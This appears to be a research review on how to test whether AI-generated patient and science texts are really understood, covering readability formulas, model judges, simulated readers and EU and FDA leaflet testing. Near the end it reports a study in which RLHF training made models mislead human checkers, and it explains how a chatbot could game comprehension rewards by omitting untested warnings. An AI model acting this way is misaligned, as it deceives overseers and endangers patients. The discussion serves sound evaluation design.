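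Readability formulas can also underestimate the difficulty of text with many abbreviations. A medical abstract full of terms such as "GCDC" and "SPE" scored at grade 10, while a children's account of artificial leaves that generate electricity scored at 16.5. When Cachola and colleagues scored ten collections of summaries, Flesch-Kincaid ranked a set of computer science abstracts as the second most readable, but Llama 3.3 70B ranked it last.

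A single score also can't suit every reader. August and colleagues found that how easy a summary seems depends on how well the reader knows its topic.

### Formulas, test scores and eye movements

All these human ratings measure perceived understanding, so a formula that matched them perfectly could still miss what readers fail to understand. Guo and colleagues tested readers of human and GPT-4 summaries and found that only one of ten automatic metrics predicted test scores. Even that result might be due to chance. If they tested each metric separately at the usual 5% level, at least one of ten independent metrics with no predictive value would pass about 40% of the time.

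Gruteke Klein and colleagues took a third approach by tracking the eye movements of 638 adults, 278 of them non-native English speakers, as they read paragraphs from *Guardian* articles. Each of the 162 paragraphs had an original version and one that language teachers had simplified, and about 106 people read each version. When text is easier, readers spend less time on each word, skip more words and jump back less often.

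The researchers then calculated two differences for every paragraph:

change in score = score of original − score of simplified version

change in reading = eye measure for original − eye measure for simplified version

A good formula's score should change a lot where simplification made reading much easier. Comparing two versions of one paragraph also keeps the topic constant, which suits a developer who wants to know which of two answers to the same question is clearer.

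The formulas predicted the eye measures poorly, and many of their correlations were indistinguishable from zero. Two commercial systems that schools use did especially badly. Six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, were also poor predictors, although models had predicted readers' ratings much better in Cachola and colleagues' comparison. Most of the methods looked better when Gruteke Klein and colleagues stopped controlling for topic, so they probably detect difficult subjects more readily than difficult writing.

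The best predictor was *surprisal*, a measure of how unexpected each word is:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word, given the words before it)

A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3, and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10. Using probabilities from a small language model, simplification lowered average surprisal from 5.01 to 4.77. Unlike the Flesch formulas, surprisal depends on word order, so the scrambled warfarin message would score much worse than the original.

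Text can become easier to read, however, without being better understood. Gruteke Klein and colleagues cite several studies in which simpler text made reading substantially easier for adult native speakers but hardly changed their comprehension scores. A patient who takes "hold" to mean "keep to" has no reason to pause at the word, so her eye movements would look like those of someone who had understood it.

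### Conclusions that depend on formulas

Researchers still use formulas as their only evidence about readability. In *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) had five language models condense more than 35,000 biomedical abstracts, usually into a sentence or two, and compared the results with summaries written by researchers. The AI summaries scored as harder to read on all seven formulas they used. Summaries by OpenAI's gpt-oss averaged a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 23.8, compared with 15.3 for the researchers' summaries.

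The sentences gpt-oss wrote averaged 37.9 words, and the researchers' averaged 22.2. By the formula, that difference alone accounts for 0.39 × 15.7, or 6.1, of the 8.5 grades between them. Lyu and Ke suspect that the models use too much jargon, but splitting the sentences would remove most of the gap without removing any jargon.

For *The Biased Oracle* (2025), Yao, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 write short speeches telling patients about a diagnosis. The speeches scored at roughly grades 9 to 13, above the recommended level for public health materials. Claude did adjust its wording to the patient's education, averaging grade 6.8 for patients with no more than a high school diploma and 12.1 for those with a medical degree. Yao and colleagues call what these grade-level scores measure "understandability", but no patient read the speeches to judge their clarity, and the researchers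 acknowledge that the measure can't be equated with comprehension.

Joshi and colleagues found much less adjustment in ELI-Why. Across several families of models, the versions for different levels of schooling often fell into overlapping grade bands. The formulas could have missed differences between the versions, such as how much background they assumed, but the crowdworkers also had trouble telling GPT-4's versions apart.

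### Language models as judges

A language model can take into account whether a text explains its terms, which probably accounts for much of its advantage over readability formulas in matching readers' ratings. Cachola and colleagues told the models not to use readability formulas and to give a 1 to any text that required expert knowledge. The reasons Llama 3.3 70B gave for low scores often concerned background knowledge and specialized terms. The results slightly overstate the models' performance, because the researchers chose the best of three prompts using the same 60 summaries on which they reported results.

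Jiang, Shi and Luo (2025) had less success in *JRE-L* when they first tried asking a model directly how readable a science article was. The model rated two accounts of a malaria test about equally, although human readers found one more accessible and the other left "low-cost paper-based microfluidic diagnostic tests" unexplained. This is one example, compared with 60 summaries, but it shows the error that matters most here, which is that a model, like an expert, can overlook a missing explanation of a term it can already interpret.

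Researchers usually validate a model judge by showing that it agrees with people. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue that this isn't enough, because the human ratings may themselves be invalid. They found that studies using one well-known set of rated summaries had given models different definitions of "fluency" and different scales from those the human raters used, which makes high agreement between the models and the raters hard to interpret.

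*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers a more rigorous procedure for deciding whether a model may replace human raters. It needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 rated items. The researcher sets one rater aside, checks item by item whether that rater or the model is closer to the other raters' judgments, and repeats this for each rater. The researcher may use the model if it reliably does as well as at least half of the raters, after an allowance for its lower cost. On nine of the paper's ten datasets, at least one model passed.

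This procedure can show that a model is as good as a panel of proxy raters, but not that the panel is right. Suppose three physicians all overestimate by 30 points how many patients will understand each text. A model that also overestimates by 30 points will pass because its estimates are close to theirs, while a model that predicts every result correctly will fail because it differs from all of them by 30 points.

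### A strong model in the role of a patient

A developer can ask a model to act as the reader instead of judging the text. The simplest way is to tell a capable model to answer as a patient or a pupil, and give it the same questions a real reader would get.

In *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to simulate patients reading hospital discharge summaries. They prompted the model with descriptions such as "someone who has never received a college degree", and also collected answers from 96 people. Each person or simulated patient read a summary and answered ten questions, eight about its contents and two about how clear or difficult it was.

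On the eight content questions, the model's answers matched those of people with a college degree 88% of the time and those of people without one 72% of the time. Random answers would have matched 28% of the time. The 88% measures agreement with people, who may have been wrong, although the abstract presents it as the rate of accurate medical guidance. The figure also seems to represent 28 matches out of 32, since there were eight questions and four summaries.

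Other descriptions gave erratic results. The match was 97% when the model simulated a man and 44% when it simulated a woman, a gap that more likely reflects an unstable method than a real difference in how men and women read. According to the abstract, performance fell below chance when the prompt included information other than education, but this is true of only one result, the simulated men's answers about difficulty, which apparently matched two times out of eight.

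The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the model's errors. One passage says the model overestimated how well people would understand long summaries, and another says it overestimated how difficult the summaries were. The answers support the first. For both long summaries, the model chose only "extremely easy" or "somewhat easy", but for one, 30% of the people chose "somewhat difficult" or "extremely difficult". So the simulated patients' ratings were too optimistic, as were most clinicians' estimates of their patients' literacy.

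The model's answers also varied too little. For one short summary, they clustered on "neither easy nor difficult", while people's answers covered all five options. A developer needs that variation to estimate what share of patients will struggle, and simulating the same patient a hundred times won't supply it.

Even a perfect match between real and simulated patients' answers would have shown little about comprehension, because many of the questions relied on self-report, such as "Do you know your diagnosis?" A real patient who misread "hold" and a simulated patient who understood it would both say they knew what to do tonight, and their answers would count as a match.

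### A weaker model as the reader

The other design uses a weaker model as the reader. In Jiang and colleagues' system, one model writes a popular article about a scientific paper. A smaller model (1.8 billion parameters, compared with the writer's 7 billion) reads the article and takes notes that explain its key terms. A third model, the editor, looks for gaps and errors in the notes and suggests changes to the article. The writer then revises the article, and the cycle repeats. A weak reader should be able to take good notes only if the article explains things well.

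In the malaria example, the small model's notes on the unclear version included little about the paper test except that it was "combined with deep learning". Its notes on a clearer version included what the test was for. This is a form of teach-back, since the notes are a restatement that someone can check. Unlike a grade level, they can also show the writer which passage to fix.

The evidence that this helps real readers is thin. Jiang and colleagues measured success mainly with three readability formulas, whose combined average fell from 12.73 for the writing model alone to 10.69 for the full system. Without the reader's notes, the average was 11.26, so the notes seem to account for part of the drop. Four people who had or were studying for master's degrees also rated 20 articles. For articles outside their own fields, they gave the system 3.65 out of 5 for readability, compared with 3.35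 for the writing model alone and 3.40 for GPT-4. Only the difference between the system and the writing model alone was statistically reliable, and nobody tested the raters' comprehension.

It is also doubtful that the reader's weakness mattered. When the researchers replaced the small reader with a 7-billion-parameter model, the average was practically the same, at 10.73. They suggest that the larger model identified fewer problems but followed instructions better.

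The instructions may explain why the two readers did equally well. They told the reader to explain a term in its own way if the article didn't, so the notes mix what the model learned from the text with what it already knew. By the third round, the notes defined a smartphone as a device with cameras, sensors and processors, which the model could easily have written without reading the article. A fairer test would ask the model the same questions with and without the text, like the no-text group in a comprehension test, and count only the improvement.

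### Predicting which questions students find hard

Exams provide much better data for checking simulated readers, because testing organizations know how many students answered each question correctly. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models more than 4,000 questions from a US medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests and the SAT, a US college admission test. The models saw the correct answers and estimated how hard each question was for students.

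The models' estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with actual difficulty, which means they put roughly 59% of pairs in the right order. The correlation was 0.41 for SAT mathematics and only 0.13 for medicine. GPT-4.1 did best overall, at 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 scored 0.34. The models also agreed with one another more than with the students' results, so averaging many of them, like averaging many physicians, would not remove their shared errors.

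The advanced models' estimates also clustered toward the easy end of the scale. A developer could correct this overall shift with some data from readers.

Li and colleagues also had the models answer the questions while playing weak, average or strong students. Playing a weak student typically changed a model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.4% on SAT mathematics, while GPT-4o's rose from 95.2% to 96.0% on the medical questions. The experiments on the curse of knowledge showed that people who know an answer also find it hard to set that knowledge aside on request.

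Many questions that students get wrong are easy for models. For 70% of the hardest third of the medical questions, more than nine in ten models answered correctly. A model that doesn't struggle with a question can't use its own struggle as a cue to the question's difficulty. Tullis and Feder give the same explanation for why people misjudge difficulty after they learn an answer. Models seem to lack this cue even for questions they get wrong. When asked to rate difficulty, they rated a question they would get wrong as harder than one they would get right only 56% of the time, where chance is 50%.

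Li and colleagues conclude that high ability often makes it harder to estimate difficulty. Their results support this for the overall level of the estimates and for role play, but much less for ordering questions by difficulty. The weakest model, Llama 2 7B, answered about 43% of the questions correctly and had a correlation of only 0.04 with student difficulty. Seeing the answers also made people's estimates more optimistic, but it improved their ordering.

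*Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from simulation. The study used 631 multiple-choice mathematics questions from a national assessment of US pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12. When the researchers asked models directly what percentage of pupils would answer correctly, the correlations with the true percentages were close to zero, and GPT-4o's correlation was no higher than 0.15.

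They then simulated classes of 300 pupils. The prompt for each pupil gave a grade, a first name and a detailed description of one of four skill levels. The model answered every question once for each pupil, and the share of correct answers became the prediction. Combining the three best models gave correlations of 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 for the three grades. A correlation of 0.82 would put about 81% of pairs in the right order, far better than any other automatic method here.

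Detailed skill descriptions may be one reason role play worked here but failed for Li and colleagues, who deliberately told the models little about weak students. The choice of models may be another reason. Acquaye and colleagues emphasize that the models weaker at mathematics simulated pupils better, and the table gives some of their results.

| Model | Questions it answers correctly as itself | Correlation with real pupils, grades 4, 8 and 12 |
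|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 0.69, 0.61, 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 0.42, 0.44, 0.44 |
| Qwen3 4B | 93% | 0.60, 0.58, 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93% | 0.60, 0.62, 0.51 |

Gemma fits the explanation that being weak at mathematics helps a model simulate pupils, but Llama was worse than either Qwen model at both mathematics and simulating pupils. Weakness may help, but a model also has to be weak in the same ways as pupils. *SMART* (2025) describes a more direct approach, which trains simulated students to perform at a set ability level instead of only telling them to.

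The simulated pupils resembled real ones much less in the mistakes they made. Acquaye and colleagues found that the most common wrong answer was the same in both groups for 31% to 47% of questions, depending on the model. A four-option question has three wrong answers, so picking one at random would match a third of the time, rather than the 25% they give as chance. Some of the models therefore did no better than guessing.

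A count of correct answers is enough to show exam builders how hard each question is, but a writer who wants to fix a text needs to know what readers will wrongly believe. If real patients fail a question about tonight's warfarin because they misunderstand the word "hold", and simulated patients fail it because they confuse warfarin with another drug, the two groups' scores might match, but the simulated patients' answers would not show the writer that "hold" is the problem.

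## Ways to put real readers into AI feedback

To find out what readers wrongly believe, a developer still has to ask some of them. Developers can do this in several ways, which don't all measure the same thing.

### The main options

| Source of feedback | What it measures | Main cost | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target readers rate the text | Perceived understanding, satisfaction | Finding the readers | Readers don't notice what they misread |
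| Target readers take a comprehension test | Whether they can use the tested facts | New questions for each text | Facts outside the test don't count |
| Target readers restate the text before anyone corrects them | What they took it to mean | Interviewers and markers | Hasty answers, lenient marking |
| People who use the product respond to it | Satisfaction, or what they did next | Privacy safeguards | Few respond, and unnoticed mistakes produce no complaint |
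| A larger or better-trained expert panel | Experts' predictions | Experts' time | Errors the experts share, and many false alarms |
| Experts judge accuracy and readers take a test | Accuracy and understanding, separately | Both groups | A poor rule for combining the two scores |

Paying readers can be inexpensive. Chan and colleagues paid $8 an hour in their study of personalized health summaries, and participants took 88 minutes on average. For the 50 people who finished, that comes to about $590 for 300 tested summaries, or about $2 per summary, before platform fees and payments to people who dropped out. The questions were probably harder to get than the readers, since medical annotators had to choose them for 119 abstracts.

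Feedback from actual users is cheap to collect once a product exists. Svikhnushina and Pu recommend prioritizing ratings from the people who had the conversation, although they acknowledge that outside ratings cost less and are easier to organize. But if the patient on warfarin doesn't realize that "hold" means to skip a dose, she may give the chatbot a thumbs-up and still take her tablet.

The chatbot could instead ask her how many tablets she plans to take tonight. This tests her comprehension during ordinary use, and the chatbot can correct a wrong answer at once. Only her first answer should count toward the rating of the original message, for the same reason as in teach-back. The results would leave out people who ignore the question, and they may have understood less than those who answer.

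Enlarging an expert panel makes sense mainly when nobody can reach the readers in time. In the Dutch leaflet study, 18 reviewers found most of the confirmed problems between them, but they also listed 110 unconfirmed ones. Training the experts looks more promising, because Schriver's students improved after reading transcripts of confused readers. A developer who interviews readers could show those transcripts to the experts who rate the remaining outputs.

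### Who counts as the audience

Recruiting starts with deciding who would rely on the answer. Drug companies face this decision when they test the leaflets that come with medicines. The European Commission's *Guideline on the Readability of the Labelling and Package Leaflet* (2009) advises choosing people who can imagine needing the medicine and who represent the patients it will treat. They don't have to be patients already. The test should exclude doctors, nurses and pharmacists, and include carers if they will be giving the medicine.

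The Commission also suggests recruiting people who don't normally take medicines, especially for new products that many people will use. By that standard, someone who has taken warfarin for ten years is a poor test reader for the "hold" message, because she has probably learned what her clinic means by it. Someone who started last week, or a daughter who fills her mother's pillbox, would be better.

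Developers can see from their logs who uses a chatbot, but the logs contain little about people who gave up after one confusing answer. A sample that matches current users may therefore leave out the readers the product serves worst.

The Commission wants companies to try to include people who find written information difficult, arguing that information the least able can use will benefit everyone. That rule is reasonable for safety instructions but less certain for longer texts, because August and colleagues found that readers who knew a topic well skipped more of the simplest summaries.

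### Why online panels miss people who read with difficulty

Most of the AI studies that tested readers recruited them online. To join an online panel, people have to find it, read its terms and follow written instructions, which excludes many who struggle with text. Researchers often add filters to keep out careless workers, and these filters also favor practiced readers. Svikhnushina and Pu required workers to have completed 10,000 approved tasks, while ELI-Why required 1,000 from its learners without qualifications.

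People also drop out. Chan and colleagues started with 397 recruits, of whom 128 were eligible and completed a profile survey. Of those, 83 finished the first stage, 68 the second and 50 the third. Participants could stop after any stage, and those who found the summaries difficult may have been more likely to stop.

The final participants' education ranged from less than high school to a doctorate, and the largest group had a high school diploma or equivalent. Yet everyone correctly answered a question about reducing a health risk, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have been more health-literate than the public. Recruiting people with less schooling evidently doesn't guarantee that a study will include people who have trouble with health information.

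Demographic quotas don't guarantee that a sample represents an AI's real readers. Guidroz and colleagues recruited adults to match the age distribution in the US census and aimed for equal numbers of men and women. But they excluded people who did not use English as a primary language, and they relied on participants' own reports of how well they understood complex English.

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) advises companies to give participants a short literacy test, because education level is not a reliable measure of literacy. One such test asks people to read medical words aloud. Another also checks whether they can work with numbers, which matters if a label gives doses by age or weight.

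If one panel member in 20 reads at the level a developer needs, recruiting 100 such readers means screening about 2,000 people. It may be easier to recruit them in places they already go. The European Commission suggests older people's meeting points, patient support groups, community centers, and parent and toddler groups.

Written questions can also exclude poor readers, who may understand the message but answer wrongly because they misread the question. The European Commission tells interviewers to ask the questions aloud. The FDA says a trained interviewer can reduce this problem, but warns that interviewers may lead people toward the right answer.

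### Payment and consent

Paying per completed task rewards people for finishing quickly. Guidroz and colleagues suspected that this incentive caused the short, unreliable written answers in their pilot studies. Svikhnushina and Pu set their pay above the US minimum wage, based on an average of 7.6 minutes per assignment. They still rejected 244 of 964 assignments because the workers' speed or contradictory answers raised concerns.

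Paying everyone for their time, at a rate that suits slow readers, is better than paying for correct answers, which would encourage people to look up the answers and would pay the weakest readers least. Interviewers should also tell participants, as the European Commission recommends, that the test is of the document and not of them, since someone who left school at 14 may have bad memories of tests.

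Before participants consent, researchers should tell them that their answers may be used to train a commercial system, that the text they read could be wrong, and what will happen to any health information they mention. Researchers should also check that participants understand the consent form, since they have little choice if they can't follow it. After the test, someone should correct any dangerous misunderstanding, because a participant may actually take a drug the text describes, such as warfarin.

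People who use a product haven't volunteered for a study, so collecting data from them requires more care. For example, the Council of the EU's (2026) compromise text for new medicines legislation would forbid technology for opening electronic medicine leaflets that allows anyone to identify, profile or track readers. The rule doesn't cover chatbots, but it shows that lawmakers may object to monitoring readers even when the results could make a text clearer.

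### How Europe tests medicine leaflets

For medicines authorized since October 30, 2005, EU law has required the package leaflet to reflect "consultations with target patient groups". The law doesn't set a number of participants or a pass mark. The European Commission's guideline gives both in an example at the end, but companies may use another method if they can justify it.

In the example, a company first decides what patients most need to know, such as how to take the medicine and which side effects are serious. It then writes questions, usually 12 to 15, and lists the correct answers. An interviewer tries the questions on three to six people, then sees participants one at a time for up to 45 minutes each. Participants look for the information in a full-color copy of the leaflet, explain it in their own words and say what they would do. The interviewer also watches for signs that they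 are lost.

The company revises the leaflet as problems emerge and tests new people until the results from a group of ten are satisfactory. Ten more people then read the same version. The leaflet passes if 90% of participants can find each piece of information and 90% of those can show that they understand it. With 20 participants, at least 16 must do both (0.9 × 0.9 × 20 = 16.2, which the Commission rounds to 16).

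At least 16 of the 20 must succeed on each question. A company may not average its results across questions, so a high score on an easy question about storage can't make up for a low score on one about the dose. The Commission also forbids trivial questions included only to ensure success.

The whole final test takes at most 15 hours of interviews. Some projects use more people. For example, *European Public Assessment Report (EPAR) summaries for the public*, a 2013 user-testing study, used 40 members of the public, in four rounds of ten, to test a document explaining why regulators had approved a medicine.

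Companies can sometimes refer to results for a similar leaflet instead of running a new test, such as one for a drug of the same class with the same safety issues. A chatbot developer who can't test every answer about blood thinners might similarly test a sample, but a chatbot's wording, unlike a printed leaflet's, can change from one answer to the next.

A new EU pharmaceutical directive will enter into force on December 23, 2026, and most of its provisions will apply from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026). Its official title, given in InfoEUROPA's *Directiva código de la Unión sobre medicamentos de uso humano* (2026), indicates that it repeals the directive on which the guideline rests. The Council's compromise text did not change the wording of the duty to consult target patient groups.

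### What 16 out of 20 guarantees

A test with 20 readers is good at catching severe problems but much less reliable for moderate ones. The table shows the chance that at least 16 of 20 randomly chosen readers answer one question correctly.

| Share of all readers who would answer correctly | Chance of passing that question |
|---|---|
| 60% | 5% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 96% |

So a leaflet that 30% of patients misunderstand on some point would pass on that point about a quarter of the time. Repeated testing can raise that chance. If a company leaves the leaflet unchanged and keeps testing groups of ten until at least eight people in one group answer correctly, the chance that this group and the next together give at least 16 correct answers is about 50%. Testing is done in rounds so that companies can fix the leaflet between them, which leaves fewer misunderstandings to miss.

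Even if 90% of patients would answer each of 15 questions correctly, the leaflet would pass all 15 only about half the time, assuming the results were independent.

Under this pass mark, a leaflet can also pass when four of the 20 participants read badly and fail every question, which should worry anyone writing for poor readers. The 16 people who succeed don't have to be the same for each question, so the leaflet could pass even if every participant got three of 15 questions wrong, provided the mistakes were spread evenly across the questions.

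Pelizzari (2024), in *The Challenges for EU User Testing Policies for Patient Information Leaflets*, argues that the advice on recruitment is too vague to ensure a representative sample and that companies have an interest in seeing their own leaflets pass. He would prefer independent testers. His evidence of bias comes mostly from research on industry-sponsored studies in general, so it gives reason to suspect companies' leaflet tests but doesn't show that they are biased. Still, the conflict of interest is real, and an AI company that tests its own chatbot has the same one.

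Pelizzari also points out that companies need to test a leaflet in only one language. A translator who chooses a word like "hold" could introduce a misunderstanding that the test could not have revealed. Participants also read in a controlled setting, while patients may read at home when they are tired or ill.

The leaflets have remained hard to read. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, describes a review in which the Commission found that leaflets often use overly complex language, and that older people and those with low literacy are at a particular disadvantage. One possible explanation is that the pass mark lets the weakest fifth of readers fail every question. The review doesn't prove that testing fails, though, because untested leaflets might be worse.

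### Label studies in the United States

People buy nonprescription drugs without a clinician to explain them, so the FDA sometimes requires companies to show that consumers understand the label. Its recommendations for doing so are not binding, but they address two weaknesses of the European example, which used a small sample and did not include people who read poorly.

Before the study, the company picks the most medically important messages and sets a target for each, such as 80% of consumers understanding when not to take the drug. The study succeeds only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above the target. A result of 16 correct answers out of 20, which passes in Europe, would miss even a 60% target because its interval runs from about 56% to 94%.

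Meeting the FDA's standard takes more people. If 90% of consumers understand a message and the target is 80%, a company needs roughly 110 participants for an 80% chance of meeting the target and 140 for a 90% chance. The sample should include people with low literacy in proportion to their share of the adult population, and enough of them to evaluate the main results for that group. Companies should report comprehension separately for people with low and normal literacy.

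When the FDA issued its guidance, experts expected some companies to need significantly larger and more expensive studies, according to Pink Sheet's *Label Comprehension Guidance May Improve Switch Outlook*.

The FDA warns that even a large comprehension study does not predict what consumers will do, and it evaluates their behavior in separate studies of actual use. For example, a patient may know that she should skip tonight's warfarin and still take it out of habit.

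A developer could use methods from both systems. Rounds of ten interviews are a quick way to find and fix what confuses people. A larger study with a target set in advance is better for deciding whether a chatbot is clear enough to release, provided the sample includes enough poor readers to check their results separately.

### Letting experts and readers judge different things

Both regulators divide the work in a way AI developers could copy. People who know the drug decide what patients must understand and what counts as a correct answer, and testing people new to the drug shows whether they understand. Chan and colleagues did much the same with their medical annotators and lay readers.

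Simply averaging experts' accuracy scores with readers' comprehension rates can favor clear but inaccurate answers. Suppose experts score answer A at 95% for accuracy and 60% of readers understand it, while answer B scores 70% for accuracy and 95% of readers understand it. B has the higher average, 82.5% against 77.5%, even though much of its content is wrong. Clarity also makes a serious error more dangerous, because a patient who understands an instruction to take the wrong dose is more likely to follow it.

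It is safer to use readers' test results to choose among answers only after experts have rejected any answers with serious errors or omissions. In this example, both A and B might fail, B because of its errors and A because too few readers understand it.

Experts still choose the questions, so it would help if a few readers first restated the message in their own words. Their versions could reveal points that no physician had thought to test.

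### Correcting proxy scores with a small reader sample

Developers can rarely test every output on readers, but they can test a random sample and use it to correct a cheaper proxy, such as a physician or a language model. The corrected estimate is

estimate = proxy mean over all items + mean of (reader − proxy) on the tested items

Suppose a chatbot produces 1,000 outputs, and a proxy predicts for each whether a target reader will understand it. The proxy passes 80% of them. The developer then picks 100 at random and gives each to one target reader, who passes or fails a comprehension test. On those 100 outputs, the proxy and the readers give these results:

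| | Reader passes | Reader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy passes | 61 | 21 | 82 |
| Proxy fails | 3 | 15 | 18 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

The mean difference between readers and proxy is 0.64 − 0.82 = −0.18, so the estimate is 0.80 − 0.18 = 0.62, or 62%. The 100 readings were enough to show that the proxy's 80% was much too high.

The correction does much less for precision. Proxy and reader disagree on 24 of the 100 outputs, so the differences have a variance of 0.24 − 0.18², or about 0.208. Treating the two samples as independent, the standard error is

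√(0.208 / 100 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000) = 0.047

The standard error of the combined estimate is 4.7 percentage points. If the developer used only the 100 reader results, the estimate would be 64%, with a standard error of √(0.64 × 0.36 / 100), or 4.8 points. Adding a thousand proxy judgments therefore reduces the standard error by only about 0.1 points.

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues developed this approach in 2023 under the name *prediction-powered inference*, and later work added a weight that reduces the influence of a poor proxy:

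estimate = reader mean on the tested items + w × (proxy mean over all items − proxy mean on the tested items)

With w = 1, this is the formula above. With w = 0.5, the estimate is 63% and the standard error falls to 4.3 points, about what the developer would get from testing 124 outputs without a proxy. So if the developer uses this proxy well, it improves precision about as much as 24 extra readings would.

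A proxy that matched readers closely would help far more. If it disagreed with them on only six of the 100 outputs, too lenient on four and too strict on two, the standard error would be about 2.9 points even without the weight. Reaching that precision with readers alone would take about 280 readings. A proxy can agree this closely only if nearly everyone or nearly no one understands each output, because otherwise individual readers are too hard to predict.

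If a proxy predicts the share of readers who will understand each output and is always 18 points too high, a sample of real readers removes the error completely. If it is too high for some outputs and too low for others, the sample still corrects the average, but the varying errors make that average less precise. The corrected average also doesn't show which outputs are unclear.

The 100 outputs must be a random sample. If the developer tests only those that look confusing, the correction will be too large for the rest. The developer should also calculate a separate correction for poor readers, because a proxy that overestimates the average reader by 18 points may overestimate poor readers by 40.

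These numbers are enough to decide whether a chatbot is close to acceptable. Comparing two good chatbots takes many more readers. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 64% to 69%, a developer would need about 1,400 readings of each version.

### What happens when training rewards approval

Once a rating becomes a training target, its flaws matter more. A system that produces many answers and keeps the highest-scoring ones will keep some because they are good and some because the rater overrated them. The more answers it tries, the more rating errors inflate the scores of those it keeps.

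If a chatbot is trained on target readers' ratings, it learns to write answers that feel clear to them. Often these answers will actually be clearer, but training on readers' confidence would have rewarded Google's simplified biology and literature texts, which didn't improve readers' scores.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provides direct evidence about correctness. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval, then had people with limited time check the models' answers to reading questions and programming tasks. The training made the answers more convincing without making the models better at the tasks, and people accepted more wrong answers than before. They were judging whether the answers were right, not whether they understood them, but unnoticed misunderstanding seems at least as easy to reward by accident as unnoticed error.

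Proxy scores can also lead to real improvements. Guidroz and colleagues used them to develop their text simplifier before testing it on readers. One language model scored each simplified text for readability from 1 to 10. Another compared it with the original and added penalty points for errors, such as 4 for an invented fact and 2 for losing a whole claim. The system divided the total penalty by 10 to get an error score. A third model kept rewriting the simplifier's instructions to raise the readability score minus the error score. The researchers stopped after 824 rounds, when improvement had leveled off.

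The simplified texts raised readers' average score, so understanding improved even though the texts were optimized for a proxy. The penalty for errors probably helped, since without it the easiest way to make a text readable is to leave out the difficult parts. But the researchers compared the simplified texts only with the originals, so a version from the first round might have helped readers just as much as one from the last.

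Any correction based on readers also goes out of date as training continues. Suppose the chatbot in the earlier example is trained on the proxy's judgments until the proxy passes 95% of its outputs, while readers pass only 66%. The old correction of −18 points would give 77%, 11 points too high. Developers therefore need new reader tests after each substantial round of training.

### Rewarding what readers understood

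A developer could reward comprehension directly, using the same kind of reward model that InstructGPT's labelers trained with their rankings. Give answer A to one target reader and answer B to another, and test both readers. If only one passes, that reader's answer wins. If both pass or both fail, discard the pair. Let p_A and p_B be the shares of readers who would understand each answer. Among the remaining pairs,

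P(A wins) = σ(ln(p_A / (1 − p_A)) − ln(p_B / (1 − p_B)))

The same equation connects scores to preferences, but here the score r is the log odds that a reader understands the answer. Suppose 95% of patients understand "skip tonight's dose" and 60% understand "hold tonight's dose". The developer would have to discard 59% of the pairs, and "skip" would win 93% of the rest. If 70% understood one answer and 64% the other, the better answer would win only 57% of the remaining pairs.

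Reader tests also produce data more slowly than rankings. One labeler can rank nine answers to the same prompt, but testing nine answers takes nine readers, because what a reader learns from one answer may help her when she is tested on the next. A developer would probably use a limited number of test results to train a model that predicts comprehension, and that model would be a proxy with its own errors.

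Simulated readers make the data much cheaper. For example, in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025), David Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a tutor model by having it talk with a simulated student about mathematics problems and rewarding it when the student could solve the problem afterwards. They also penalized it for giving the solution away, because a tutor that states the answer can raise the student's score without teaching anything. Success with simulated students doesn't establish that real students would learn as much.

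Texts for patients carry a similar risk of teaching to the test. If the reward depends on two questions about the warfarin message, one about tonight's dose and one about the call to the clinic, the chatbot may learn to answer those two prominently and drop everything else. That could improve the message on those two points, but if no question covers bleeding, the chatbot can leave out the bleeding warning without lowering its reward.

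The chatbot may also learn to match the questions' wording, so that readers can find the right option without understanding it. The European Commission advises phrasing questions differently from the leaflet, but this only helps if the writer can't adapt to the questions, and in training the chatbot effectively gets thousands of attempts at them.

Developers can make it harder for a chatbot to tailor its answers to the test questions by drawing them at random from a large set, written from the facts experts consider essential and not from the chatbot's answer. They can also keep a second set of questions and a second group of readers out of training. If scores rise on the training questions but stay flat on the others, the chatbot has learned to tailor its answers to the training questions.
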